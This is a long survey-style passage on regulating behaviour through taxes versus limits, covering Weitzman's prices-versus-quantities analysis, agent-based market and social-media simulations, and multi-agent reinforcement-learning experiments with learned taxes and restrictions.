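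This holds only if the uncertainty about benefits is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs. If the two have covariance *k*, Weitzman's formula has an additional term, −*k*/*c*. Suppose that in the first version of the example the marginal benefit is 0.5 higher when costs are high and 0.5 lower when they are low. Then *k* is 1 and the advantage of the tax disappears. A heatwave could have this effect if it raised the demand for power and trapped smog over a city at the same time. The tax would then let a power station reduce its pollution least on the days when clean air was most valuable.

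### Thresholds and constant harms

A large *b* means the harm from another tonne rises quickly as emissions grow. Weitzman's example is a river close to the pollution level that makes it unfit for swimming. A little more pollution ends the swimming, while a little less brings hardly any gain. Under a tax, emissions cross that threshold whenever cleaning up costs more than the regulator expected. A limit keeps emissions below it, even if the last few cuts are expensive.

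He makes the same argument about a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Too few would mean disaster and extra ones would be useless, so it is better for the government to order the right number, even from airlines with high costs. Offering a price per flight would attract the airlines that could fly most cheaply, but it might bring too few flights or too many. A similar argument applies to factories that depend on one another's parts. If a specialised ball bearing runs short, machines and materials further along the line stand idle, and the loss far exceeds the value of the missing bearings.

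At the other extreme, *b* is 0 and every tonne does the same harm. A tax equal to that harm is perfect, because the factory makes exactly the cuts that cost less than the harm they prevent. Under a limit, the factory has to make cuts that aren't worth their cost when costs are high, and can skip worthwhile ones when costs are low. With the same *c* and *s*² as before, the tax is better by 1.

If *c*, the slope of marginal cost, is very large, the factory cuts almost the same amount under either instrument. If *c* is close to 0, a small error in the tax rate causes a very large change in emissions. Weitzman concluded that a tax can go badly wrong in more situations than a limit can, because either a large *b* or a small *c* is enough. Planners who are unsure of both slopes may therefore prefer limits as the more cautious choice.

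### What the formula assumes

The tax works only if the factory's manager compares the cost of each further cut with the tax. A manager who cuts emissions out of habit, or to impress the neighbours, will settle on a different level of emissions. Under a limit, such a manager still emits the right amount but may spend more than necessary to do so. Weitzman notes that producers under a limit still have a motive to keep costs down as long as they bear at least part of them.

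If the factory ignores the tax, the loss is far larger than the differences above. In the first version of the example, cutting emissions from 10 tonnes to 5 is worth 37.5 on average, and the tax improves on this by only 0.5. A chance of just over 1% that the factory will ignore the tax is therefore enough to make the limit better. This assumes that the limit is not enforced by a fine, which the factory might also ignore.

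A tax needs more monitoring than a limit, because the regulator has to measure how much the factory emits rather than only check whether emissions are above or below a line. For open-pit mines that pollute nearby waterways, Weitzman thought it difficult or impossible to record how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but fairly easy to check that the mine has installed the required equipment. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, considered cases where regulators cannot easily observe the polluting activity, and where the amount of pollution depends partly on chance and partly on the effort to reduce it. Neither a charge per tonne nor a limit in tonnes works in these cases, so Segerson looked for other incentives.

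The derivation also assumes that marginal costs and benefits are linear. *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty* lists this as a key assumption behind this kind of result, along with an error that is added to marginal cost. Weitzman defended these assumptions as an approximation for small errors around the planned level. The approximation is less reliable when there is a sharp threshold, because marginal harm can then jump within the range over which emissions vary. The formula still shows why a limit helps in such a case, but its numerical value may be far off.

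### Several polluters

Suppose four smaller factories replace the single one. Each emits 2.5 tonnes without intervention and has a marginal cost of 10 + 8*q* + *θ*, where *q* is its cut and its *θ* is independent of the others. If all four had the same *θ*, cutting a given total would cost the same as before. This example uses the steeper benefit curve, for which the limit was better than the tax by 1.

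If the regulator limits each factory to 1.25 tonnes, the tax is now better by 0.5. Under the tax, factories with low costs do more of the cutting, which makes any given total cheaper to reach. High costs at one factory also partly offset low costs at another, so total emissions vary less. Weitzman showed that, in general, having more polluters with independent costs strengthens the case for a tax.

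The regulator can also get most of this saving from a limit, by issuing permits for 5 tonnes in total and letting the factories trade them. Factories with high costs buy permits from those with low costs. In the example, tradable permits are better than the individual limits by 0.75, and so better than the tax by 0.25. With the flatter benefit curve, the tax would be better than the permits by 0.125. So the choice between taxes and tradable permits depends on the same comparison of *b* and *c* as before.

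Trading can also do damage if a tonne from one factory is not equivalent to a tonne from another. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that tradable limits are never the most efficient instrument when the benefits of reducing different kinds of pollution are independent. For example, if two factories pollute separate rivers, a trade that leaves the total unchanged can push one river past its threshold.

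### Permits with a fee and a subsidy

In *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed combining a tax with a limit. The regulator issues permits, charges a fee for each tonne emitted without one, and pays a smaller subsidy for each permit left unused. If firms can trade permits, the price stays between the subsidy and the fee, because no firm will pay more for a permit than the fee it avoids or sell one for less than the subsidy.

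In the example with one factory and the steeper benefit curve, the regulator could issue permits for 5 tonnes and set the fee at 21.33 and the subsidy at 18.67. If costs are high, cutting to 5 tonnes is more expensive than paying the fee, so the factory emits 5.33 and pays for the excess. If costs are low, it cuts emissions to 4.67 to collect the subsidy. Both are the ideal amounts in the table. With a wider range of possible costs, two rates could only approximate the ideal.

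The best combination is at least as good as the best flat tax or the best limit, because it includes both as special cases. If the fee equals the subsidy, the factory faces the same price for every tonne, as it would under a tax. If the fee is prohibitive and the subsidy is zero, the permits act as an ordinary limit. A regulator who doesn't know whether *b* or *c* is larger can therefore hold emissions near a target while letting them vary somewhat when costs turn out very different from the forecast.

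### A tax that follows the harm

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that limits do better than taxes in Weitzman's analysis only because he requires the tax to be flat. In the steeper example, emissions of *e* tonnes do a total harm of 2*e*². If the regulator sets the tax bill at 2*e*², the factory pays for all the harm as well as for its cuts. It then emits 5.33 tonnes when costs are high and 4.67 when they are low, which is ideal in both cases. The regulator can set this tax without knowing anything about the factory's costs, but to choose the best flat tax or limit it would need to know how likely each cost was.

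Kaplow and Shavell treat a limit as an extreme version of such a tax, zero up to the limit and prohibitive beyond it. We have no reason to expect the best tax schedule to have this shape unless the harm from pollution rises in the same way.

A tax can do at least as well as a limit even when the harm is also uncertain. Suppose the total harm is equally likely to be *e*² or 3*e*². The regulator can charge the expected harm, 2*e*². The factory then minimises the cost of its cuts plus the expected harm, as would a planner who knew the factory's costs but not the true harm. No limit can do better than that planner. If harm and costs are correlated, the best tax schedule is somewhat different, but Kaplow and Shavell argue that it is still better than a limit.

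Weitzman had anticipated part of this criticism. He accepted that there was no theoretical reason to exclude a full schedule of charges, but said he compared flat prices and fixed quantities because they are simple, familiar and easy to understand. Kaplow and Shavell reply that taxpayers already cope with income tax tables. Their reply is persuasive for a single factory, which only has to look up the charge for its own emissions.

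With many polluters, the harm done by one factory's next tonne depends on what all the others emit, so no factory can work out its tax rate from its own emissions alone. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, studied tax schedules that each firm can apply without knowing what the others emit. But if firms face different marginal rates under these schedules, some of the cheapest cuts are not made. The best schedule is steeper when the regulator is more uncertain about costs overall, and flatter when it can see that firms differ. Kennedy et al. also note that regulators rarely use the more elaborate schemes that theorists have proposed.

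Kaplow and Shavell suggest calculating the tax rate from total emissions at the end of each week or so, and expect firms to become good at predicting it. Alternatively, the regulator could announce a flat rate and revise it later. If the factory in the steeper example emits 6 tonnes under a tax of 20, the regulator can infer that its costs are high and raise the tax to 21.33, which brings emissions to the ideal level. Under a limit, the factory emits 5 tonnes whatever its costs, so the regulator learns nothing about those costs from its emissions. A factory that foresees the revision may cut emissions further to keep the next tax down, but this matters less when there are many small polluters.

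The regulator can also adjust the number of permits. If permits trade for more than the harm done by another tonne, the regulator should issue more of them. Another scheme, which Kaplow and Shavell trace to Collinge and Oates (1982) among others, attaches a different usage fee to each permit. If *e* tonnes do a total harm of 2*e*², the first permit carries a fee of 2, the second 6 and the third 10, each equal to the harm added by that tonne. Permits with low fees sell for more, so every firm faces the same combined price for a permit and its fee. Firms stop using permits when the next fee exceeds what another tonne is worth to them. Total emissions then respond to costs without the regulator revising anything.

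Weitzman agreed that his comparison would not matter if regulators could continually revise the tax or limit and firms adjusted at once. But he thought new uncertainties would keep arising, and firms would be bound by each decision until the next revision. His formula measures the loss between revisions, so it matters most when costs change faster than the regulator can respond and when no schedule of charges is practical.

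### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguishes a price, which is money charged for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which is a penalty for doing something forbidden. According to a 1985 summary in the magazine *Regulation*, people respond differently to the two because a price rises gradually with the amount of the activity, whereas the cost of a sanction jumps as soon as someone does what is forbidden.

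Suppose the law allows the factory to emit 5 tonnes and imposes a single fine for any excess. Complying costs the factory 85 when costs are high and 65 when they are low, so a fine of 200 deters it in both cases, and doubling the fine would not change emissions. Lowering the limit to 4 tonnes, however, cuts emissions by one tonne. Under a tax, the rate does affect emissions, and raising it from 20 to 22 also cuts them by one tonne. If the fine is only 75, the factory complies when costs are low. When costs are high, it pays the fine and emits all 10 tonnes, because the fine does not increase with the excess.

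Cooter advises officials to use sanctions when they know how people ought to behave but cannot measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know the best level of the activity. Weitzman's regulator knows the harm but not the costs that determine the best level, so Cooter's rule favours a price even in the steeper example, where a flat tax does worse than a limit. The two results are compatible because a tax that varies with the harm is also a price, and it does better than either the flat tax or the limit.

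Cooter also thought that economists overlook the moral side of law, and that some misbehaviour should not be for sale. A price depends only on the harm done, so a company that poisons a river deliberately would owe the same as one that does it by accident. Sanctions can be heavier for the deliberate act, because they may be meant to punish as well as compensate.

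## Simulated markets and social networks: taxes, trading halts and limits on exposure

Weitzman's factory works out its cheapest response to a tax and sticks to it. Traders and social media users instead follow rules of thumb, copy whatever has worked recently and keep reacting to one another, so the group may never settle into an equilibrium that a designer could calculate. Researchers study such groups with *agent-based models*, simulations that give each agent a rule of behaviour and track what the population does.

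To test a policy, a modeller writes the rules and adjusts them until the simulation shows the same broad patterns as real data. The modeller then adds the policy, runs the simulation again and compares the results. Unlike a regulator, the modeller can replay the same random shocks, raise a tax in small steps and measure things that nobody can observe in a real market, such as the gap between a share's price and its true worth.

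### Trend followers and value traders

*The Use of Agent-Based Financial Market Models to Test the Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies* (Westerhoff, 2008) tests transaction taxes and trading halts in the same artificial market. The tax is a form of external shaping, while the halt is a form of restriction because it stops trading once the price has moved too far.

The market has a single asset and two trading strategies. Trend followers expect the latest price change to continue, and value traders expect the price to return to the asset's fundamental value. If *P*ₜ is the logarithm of the price in period *t* and *F* is the logarithm of the fundamental value, their orders are

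trend followers: *b*(*P*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁) + *β*ₜ,

value traders: *c*(*F* − *P*ₜ) + *γ*ₜ.

Positive orders are purchases and negative orders are sales. Westerhoff sets *b* and *c* to 0.04, and the random terms *β* and *γ* stand for the many variations of each strategy. The price then moves by the average order, weighted by the share of traders using each strategy, plus a random shock.

Traders can switch strategies or stop trading. Each strategy's score is its latest profit plus 97.5% of its previous score, while not trading always scores 0. The share of traders who choose an option is proportional to *e*^(300 × score), so a strategy with a score of 0.01 attracts about 20 times as many traders as not trading.

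With these settings, the simulated prices have bubbles and crashes, extreme changes more often than a normal distribution would produce, and alternating calm and turbulent periods. As in real markets, the direction of one price change is almost no help in predicting the direction of the next.

### Taxing trades or stopping them

The tax lowers the strategies' scores. Suppose a trader buys at 100 and sells at 100.50. Without a tax the profit is 0.50, but a tax of 0.3% on both the purchase and the sale comes to about 0.60, which turns the profit into a loss. Because of the lower score, fewer traders use the strategy in the next period.

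In one of Westerhoff's example runs, the 0.3% tax cut volatility, the average price change per period, from about 1.7% to 0.9%. It also cut mispricing, the average gap between price and fundamental value, from about 11% to 5%. The random shocks alone would move the price by about 0.8% a period, so the tax removed nearly all the volatility the traders had added.

The tax calms the market largely by keeping out trend followers, whose orders Westerhoff assumed to be erratic. The random part of a trend follower's order has a standard deviation of 0.05, five times as large as for value traders. The trend rule itself hardly moves the price, since a 2% price rise adds only 0.0008 to the order. A much higher tax would drive out the value traders too, and nothing would then pull the price back towards the fundamental value.

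The halt changes the price equation instead of the scores. If the orders would move the log price by more than a limit *h*, the log price moves by exactly *h*, the exchange cancels the unfilled orders, and trading resumes in the next period. With *h* at 0.04, a rise that would have been 6% stops at about 4%.

If price changes are roughly bell-shaped and traders keep the same mix of strategies, a rough calculation suggests that a halt with a 4% limit would lower average volatility only slightly. Lowering it to 0.9%, as the tax did, would take a limit of a little over 1%, which would interrupt trading in around half of all periods. This comparison is harsh on halts, because exchanges use them against rare crashes, and they leave ordinary trades alone while a tax makes every trade more expensive.

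The basic version of the model overstates how much trading halts reduce mispricing, because the fundamental value never changes. If a halt allowed no price movement and the price started at the fundamental value, there would never be any mispricing. When the value moves, a tight halt can also keep the price from catching up. Westerhoff therefore needed further halt experiments, in which the value follows a random walk.

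Volatility and price accuracy are also incomplete measures of social welfare, because they leave out the useful trades that a tax or a halt prevents.

A later model adds high-frequency traders, who use programs to trade much faster than everyone else. Jacob Leal and Napoletano (2016), in *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience*, used it to test transaction taxes, several kinds of trading halt, fees for cancelling orders and minimum times for leaving orders open. They found that policies that reduced volatility and sudden crashes also slowed the recovery after a crash. In this model, high-frequency traders cause many of the crashes but also do much of the buying that ends them.

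### Other markets and thinner markets

A tax may also move speculation elsewhere. Westerhoff and Dieci (2006), in *The effectiveness of Keynes-Tobin transaction taxes when heterogeneous agents can trade in different markets*, model traders who choose between two markets, or stay out of both, based on what has been profitable. Taxing only one market made its prices more stable but made prices in the other less stable. A regulator who looked only at the taxed market would overestimate the benefit.

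The effect of a transaction tax also depends on how the market matches buyers with sellers. In Westerhoff's 2008 model, an order of a given size always moves the price by the same amount, however many other people are trading. Pellizzari and Westerhoff (2009), in *Some effects of transaction taxes under different microstructures*, also simulated a continuous double auction, in which traders post offers to buy and sell and a trade happens whenever two offers match. A tax is unlikely to stabilise prices in that market because it drives traders away, and with fewer offers on the books each remaining order moves the price more. Fricke and Lux (2013), in *The Effects of a Financial Transaction Tax in an Artificial Financial Market*, likewise argue that any estimate of a tax's effect has to include how traders change their strategies and how this affects the supply of offers.

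### Traders that learn

The economist Robert Lucas raised a more general objection, now called the Lucas critique. He argued that people choose their rules of behaviour to suit their circumstances, so a new policy will change those rules, and a model that keeps them fixed will mispredict the result. The objection partly applies to Westerhoff's model, whose traders can abandon an unprofitable strategy but cannot invent a new one, such as trading less often to save tax.

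*ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) replaced fixed rules with reinforcement learning. In one experiment, traders repeatedly decide whether to enter a market with limited capacity. Staying out pays 1. Entering pays more than 1 if the market is below capacity and less if it is above capacity. A trader who switches between entering and staying out pays a tax of up to 10% of that period's payoff. The rate is set by a second learning program whose only objective is to keep the number of entrants steady.

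Evans and colleagues tested the tax at nine capacities, and it reduced fluctuations at seven. At a capacity of 10, the standard deviation of the number of entrants fell from 3.67 to 1.49, but at 16 it rose from 1.39 to 1.97. This supports the idea that a tax can still stabilize trading when traders learn to respond to it. But it is weak evidence about financial markets, because the game has no prices and a market that was always half empty would meet the program's goal equally well. The experiment did not include trading halts.

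Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, tested a restriction similar to Westerhoff's halt. They trained one large trader to maximise its wealth in a market with 20,000 small traders who follow recent trends. The large trader learned to buy, push the price up and then sell to the small traders, repeating this about nine times in 2,000 trading days. The market did not let prices move by more than 10% a day. When they removed this limit, the large trader's average return rose from 36.7% to 37.6%, well within the variation between runs.

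A daily limit may have little effect on a scheme whose cycles last about 222 days. But the trader had learned its strategy with the limit in place, and Zhou and colleagues did not retrain it without the limit. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a trader would learn to do in a market without limits, which is the question raised by the Lucas critique.

The self-sustaining cycles in their model may depend on the assumption that an order moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size. In a simplified version of the equations, the cycles disappear if the price moves in direct proportion to the order's size, as it does in Westerhoff's market.

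Even a trading halt that would help may not start in time. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated language-model traders reacting to a fake headline, and the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks started in none of 300 runs.

### Changing what users see

A social media platform could try to improve political debate by paying users for constructive posts (external shaping) or by controlling which posts they see (restriction). *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested six forms of restriction on a simulated platform whose 500 users were language-model agents. Each agent had a profile based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters.

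At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow another user. Users saw ten posts at a time. Five came from accounts they followed and five from strangers, with popular posts more likely to appear. Larooij and Törnberg ran each version of the platform five times and looked for three problems.

The first problem was political separation. The E–I index, which is the share of follows that cross political lines minus the share that do not, averaged −0.84, so about 92% of follows stayed within a political group. The second was unequal attention. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one user has nearly everything, was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. The third was a slight advantage for extreme users. The correlation between how partisan users were and how many followers they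 had was 0.11, and in one of the five runs it was only 0.01.

They then changed the platform in six ways:

| Change | Followers of the most popular user | Effect on the three problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show strangers' posts by date, not popularity | 56 | Attention much more equal, but a larger advantage for extreme users |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Attention somewhat more equal |
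| Favour posts from political opponents | 188 | Little change |
| Favour posts that score well for empathy and reasoning | 168 | Smaller advantage for extreme users and slightly less separation, but attention slightly less equal |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Little change |
| Hide user biographies | 192 | Little change |

Ordering strangers' posts by date had the largest effect. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts, because popularity no longer made posts more visible. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may have stood out more once the feed stopped favouring popular ones. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning moved the E–I index from −0.84 to −0.74, so about 13% of follows crossed political lines instead of 8%. When the counts were hidden, users followed and reposted more, apparently because they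 could no longer use the numbers to decide who was worth following.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come more from the basic structure of social media, in which people react to posts and build their networks through reposts, than from recommendation algorithms. Their results support this for political separation, which hardly changed when they removed the algorithm. They support it much less for inequality in attention, which fell sharply when the platform stopped favouring popular posts.

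They also treat their results as upper limits on what such changes could achieve, because they made each change more extreme than a real company would. But the four changes to the feed affected only the five posts from strangers, not the five from accounts that users followed. A platform that reordered the whole feed might achieve more.

### Whether the simulated users behave like people

A simulation that matches familiar patterns may still mispredict a policy's effects, because different rules of behaviour can produce the same patterns but lead to different responses to the policy. Larooij and Törnberg reply that they wanted a minimal model that could reveal a mechanism, not a precise copy of a platform. They obtained similar patterns on the original platform with two other language models. They accept that such simulations are even harder to check against data than older agent-based models,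 and call their findings a starting point for further research.

Comparisons with people give mixed results. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language-model agents into a trading experiment well known for producing bubbles among human participants. The agents did not reliably produce large bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's do. A trading halt tested on such agents might look unnecessary only because they are less prone to bubbles than the traders it is meant for.

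Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, checked a policy's effect directly. They simulated 13,835 users and replaced two or four of the 40 posts in each feed with news from reliable outlets. For each extra percentage point of news in the feed, the share of users' activity that involved news rose by 1.33 points when two posts were replaced and by 1.11 when four were. In a field experiment on YouTube, the share of news among the videos people watched rose by 1.36 points for each extra point of news. The similar results are encouraging, although clicking on posts and watching videos are different activities.

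The most effective change in the simulation had no such check. When Li and colleagues moved the two added posts to the first and third places in the feed, the news share of activity rose to 40.8%, compared with 7.6% when they placed them at random. In the unaltered feed, 70% of activity already involved the first three posts, whether or not they were news. A person scrolls through a feed, whereas the language model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may favour whatever comes first. People also pay more attention to posts near the top, but nobody knows how much of the simulated effect would occur with real users. Larooij and Törnberg's main experiments used the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, and also changed which posts users saw, so a similar bias could have affected their results.

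These simulated users also do not adapt to a policy as people might. If a platform favoured posts that scored well for empathy, people who wanted attention would learn to write them, whether or not the posts were more constructive. People who disliked the new feed might leave, and Larooij and Törnberg note that their model does not cover users' satisfaction. Agents that learn to adapt to whatever policy is in force, like the traders Evans and colleagues simulated, would address part of this problem, but the modeller would first have to decide what the users want.

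Modellers generally make modest claims for the method. Westerhoff describes agent-based models as artificial laboratories and presents his findings as initial insights from small models, to be checked against other models and laboratory experiments with people. Li and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which policies are worth an expensive human trial. They also propose that researchers record a simulation's prediction before running the experiment with people, which is a stricter test than matching known results.

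## Reinforcement-learning games: changed rewards, restricted actions and contracts

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to make actions followed by more reward more likely. When several selfish agents learn at the same time, each usually treats the others as part of its surroundings, and they often learn to defect in social dilemmas.

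Games between learned agents are convenient for comparing the two approaches because the experimenter can change any reward or remove any action in software. But most researchers have tested only one approach at a time.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Two simulated worlds have become standard tests. In both, agents move around a map and get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) used versions with seven agents.

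In Harvest, apples grow in patches and regrow faster when more apples remain in the patch, but an empty patch never recovers. Whoever picks an apple gets the whole reward, while the slower regrowth hurts everyone. When Willis and colleagues trained selfish agents, groups of two to four kept the patches alive, but groups of five to seven emptied them. A single agent collected more than any group.

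In Cleanup, pollution builds up in a river over time, and apples stop growing when it reaches 40%. Agents can clean the river but get no reward for it, and at least two must clean at once to reduce the pollution. In one recording, three selfish agents cleaned at the start, left when the first apples appeared, and returned only after apples had stopped growing.

Agents pick too much in Harvest and clean too little in Cleanup. A rule can fairly easily forbid picking, but it is harder to get agents to clean only by forbidding other actions.

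### A planner that pays the players

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) studies payments in much simpler games, where two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. A third program, the planner, sees their choices and can add or subtract up to 3 from each player's reward. It aims to maximise social welfare *V*, the sum of the players' original rewards.

The planner's payments are not part of *V*, so they affect it only by changing what the players learn. The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead. If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are numbers that set how likely each player is to cooperate, and the next step changes them by Δ*θ*₁ and Δ*θ*₂, then welfare rises by about

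Δ*θ*₁ · ∂*V*/∂*θ*₁ + Δ*θ*₂ · ∂*V*/∂*θ*₂.

Payments influence the two steps, and the planner adjusts its payments to make this sum larger.

Baumann and colleagues tested three games. In all three, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but the games differ in their payoffs when only one player defects. The percentages below are the probability that both cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

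| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs to a lone defector and its partner | 4, 0 | 3.5, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Without the planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| After 4,000 rounds with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After 4,000 more rounds without it | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

At first the planner mostly rewarded cooperation. Once cooperation was common, the planner could intervene less by punishing the occasional defection instead, and the total rewards and penalties it gave out fell towards zero.

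Cooperation survived without the planner only in the stag hunt. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns an average reward of 3*p* and defecting earns 1 + *p*, so cooperation is better once *p* is above a half. The players started with a probability of a quarter and would have drifted into defection, but the planner raised it above a half, and they then had no reason to go back. In the other two games, a player whose partner cooperates always gains by defecting, so the planner has to keep intervening to maintain cooperation. The 53.8% figure for chicken varied widely between runs and might have fallen further in longer runs.

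Baumann and colleagues left changes to the players' available actions for future work. Removing the option to defect would have produced full cooperation from the first round in all three games, but the effect would have ended with the ban, even in the stag hunt. These players learn by comparing the rewards from cooperating and defecting, which they can't do with only one action available. Their underlying probability of cooperating would have stayed at a quarter throughout the ban, and they would have gradually learned to defect afterwards.

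Payment required much more information than a ban would. The planner had access to the players' policies and learning method. When it had to estimate expected rewards from observed play, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in chicken, although it stayed at 96% in the stag hunt. Average payments in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 0.77 to 3.31 per round, while moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation adds only 4 to the total reward.

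### A tax learned by trial and error

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, applied a similar idea to Cleanup. Their tax planner is itself a reinforcement-learning agent that sees the whole map and everyone's actions, and whose reward is the total that all the agents earn. At each step it sets a tax rate *t*ᵢ for each agent and a share *a*ᵢ of the revenue for that agent to receive. If agent *i* earned *r*ᵢ, its reward changes by

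−*t*ᵢ*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ(*t*₁*r*₁ + *t*₂*r*₂ + …).

An agent that cleans earns nothing and so pays no tax, but it can still receive a share of what the harvesters pay.

In an example with five agents, one became a full-time cleaner and received large allowances, two divided their time between cleaning and harvesting, and two harvested and paid heavy taxes. Total reward was higher than with the other learning methods Hua and colleagues tested on this map. The evidence from their two-agent versions is weaker. On the smallest map, ordinary selfish learners came close to the best total reward without any tax.

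Hua and colleagues say the scheme approximates the ideal Pigouvian tax, but their definition of that tax is doubtful. They base it on how far the total reward falls when one agent departs from the best joint choice. In the prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0, defection lowers the total from 6 to 5. A tax of 1 would leave the defector with 4, still more than the 3 it gets for cooperating. The usual Pigouvian tax would be 3, the harm to the partner, and would deter defection. This doesn't undermine the experiments, because the planner learns whatever rates raise the total reward and never calculates the tax from the definition.

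### How much agents must share

Willis and colleagues replaced the planner with a single number. Each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With *n* agents, agent *i* ends up with

*sR*ᵢ + (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards),

where *R*ᵢ is what it earned itself. If *s* is 1, agents are fully selfish. If *s* is 1/*n*, everyone gets the same amount and has the same interest in the total. The *self-interest level* is the largest *s* at which every agent still prefers to cooperate.

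The level can be calculated for the two-player dilemma above, where mutual defection pays 1 each and *s* is the share of their earnings that players keep. Against a cooperator, defecting pays 5*s* after sharing and cooperating pays 3, so cooperating is better if *s* is below 0.6. Against a defector, cooperating pays 5(1 − *s*) and defecting pays 1, so cooperating is better if *s* is below 0.8. Cooperation is therefore always better if the players keep less than 60% of what they earn.

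In Harvest and Cleanup, Willis and colleagues had to find by experiment the largest *s* at which the total was not significantly worse than the best they had measured. They trained selfish agents first, to make cooperation as hard to reach as possible, and then lowered *s* in stages.

In Harvest, the average total jumped from 295 at *s* = 0.33 to 540 at *s* = 0.29, so they put the level between those values. In Cleanup, they put it between 0.25 and 0.29. At these levels, an agent gives its own apples only two or two and a half times the weight it gives each other agent's. The Cleanup estimate is less certain because the total was 4,173 at *s* = 0.29, compared with 4,613 at 0.25. With only five runs, that difference was significant at their 10% threshold but would not have been at the more common 5%.

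One agent in Cleanup learned to clean full-time and pick no apples, as also happened under the learned tax. Sharing everything equally was not the best arrangement in either world. Willis and colleagues suggest that agents learn more easily when their actions have a larger effect on their own reward.

Sharing rewards made no improvement in a third world, Externality Mushrooms. Its five agents can eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 divided among all five. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green benefits later when the others eat the new ones. Selfish agents therefore do better by eating green, even though the game looks like a social dilemma. Agents trained in the full group from the start did not discover this, but they learned it when Willis and colleagues began with one agent and gradually added the rest. The agents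 needed better training, but a designer who saw only their low total reward might have introduced a tax.

### Generous agents among selfish ones

Agents with their own objectives could agree by contract to share rewards, which would be external shaping. A developer could instead use shared rewards only in training, hoping that the agents' objectives would still include the group's welfare afterwards. That would be internal shaping, and it leaves the agents open to exploitation.

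Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, argue that agents trained to consider the group can limit the harm they cause but can't regulate less generous agents. Willis and colleagues' results support part of this. When they mixed cooperative and selfish policies in Harvest, the selfish ones always earned more, however many of the others cooperated, so a newcomer not trained to share would profit from the others' restraint.

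Zhou, Hong and Kao propose agents that return help and harm. Each keeps a running balance of how much another agent has helped or harmed it, minus what it has already returned, and receives extra reward for actions that settle the balance. The researchers report that these agents got purely selfish learners to cooperate in two-player games. The objection is weaker against a tax planner, which can tax the newcomer like any other agent, provided the newcomer responds to the tax.

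### Learning what to forbid

Oesterle's designer, a governor, learns restrictions much as Hua and colleagues' planner learns taxes. The governor is also a reinforcement-learning agent, and before each agent acts, it chooses which actions to allow. It sees the agents' actions but not their goals, and it must allow the same actions to any two agents that observe the same thing.

His test is the Dining Diplomats' Problem. Diplomats sit in a circle, and each plays a card and sees only the cards of their two neighbours. The governor gets a reward of 1 when the whole table plays the same card and 0 otherwise. Each diplomat gets a reward of 1 for matching both neighbours.

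Five diplomats with 3 kinds of card did fairly well without a governor and almost perfectly with one. Fifteen diplomats with 7 kinds never succeeded without a governor. With 20 diplomats and 10 kinds, the governed group still matched in more than 15 to 20% of rounds in four runs out of ten. The governor forbade about half the cards at any time and let the diplomats choose among the rest.

Oesterle also tested a version he calls "full control", which did worse on the larger tables. He concludes that combining the governor's view of the whole table with the diplomats' local knowledge works better. But the governor had the same powers in both versions. The difference was that under full control the diplomats, like the governor, were rewarded only when the entire table matched. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of giving the agents more informative rewards while keeping the available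 restrictions the same.

Allowing everyone the same single card is also a trivial solution to the problem. The governor failed to find it on the largest table because it learned only from successes, and random play there would succeed about once in 10¹⁹ rounds. When Oesterle penalised the governor for restricting too much, it dropped nearly all its rules early in training and often never found any that worked.

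The diplomats all want to match, so they face a coordination problem, not a social dilemma. Oesterle leaves open how the method would cope with conflicting goals, though he comes closer to such a conflict in a version of the two-firm market. There the governor watched the firms until their output settled, estimated the price and cost figures from their behavior, and then imposed a limit. Both firms' profits rose at once. Unlike the SOAR search, this method does not need the agents' exact utilities in advance, but only because the governor already knew their form.

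In another of his experiments, a navigation task, a single agent has to cross a field with seven obstacles that it cannot see. A separate program uses the obstacles to compute which directions lead to a collision and forbids them, without any learning. The agent then takes the permitted direction nearest to the one it chose. It reached its goal much more often with the restrictions, which here mainly supply missing information, though its routes were still long.

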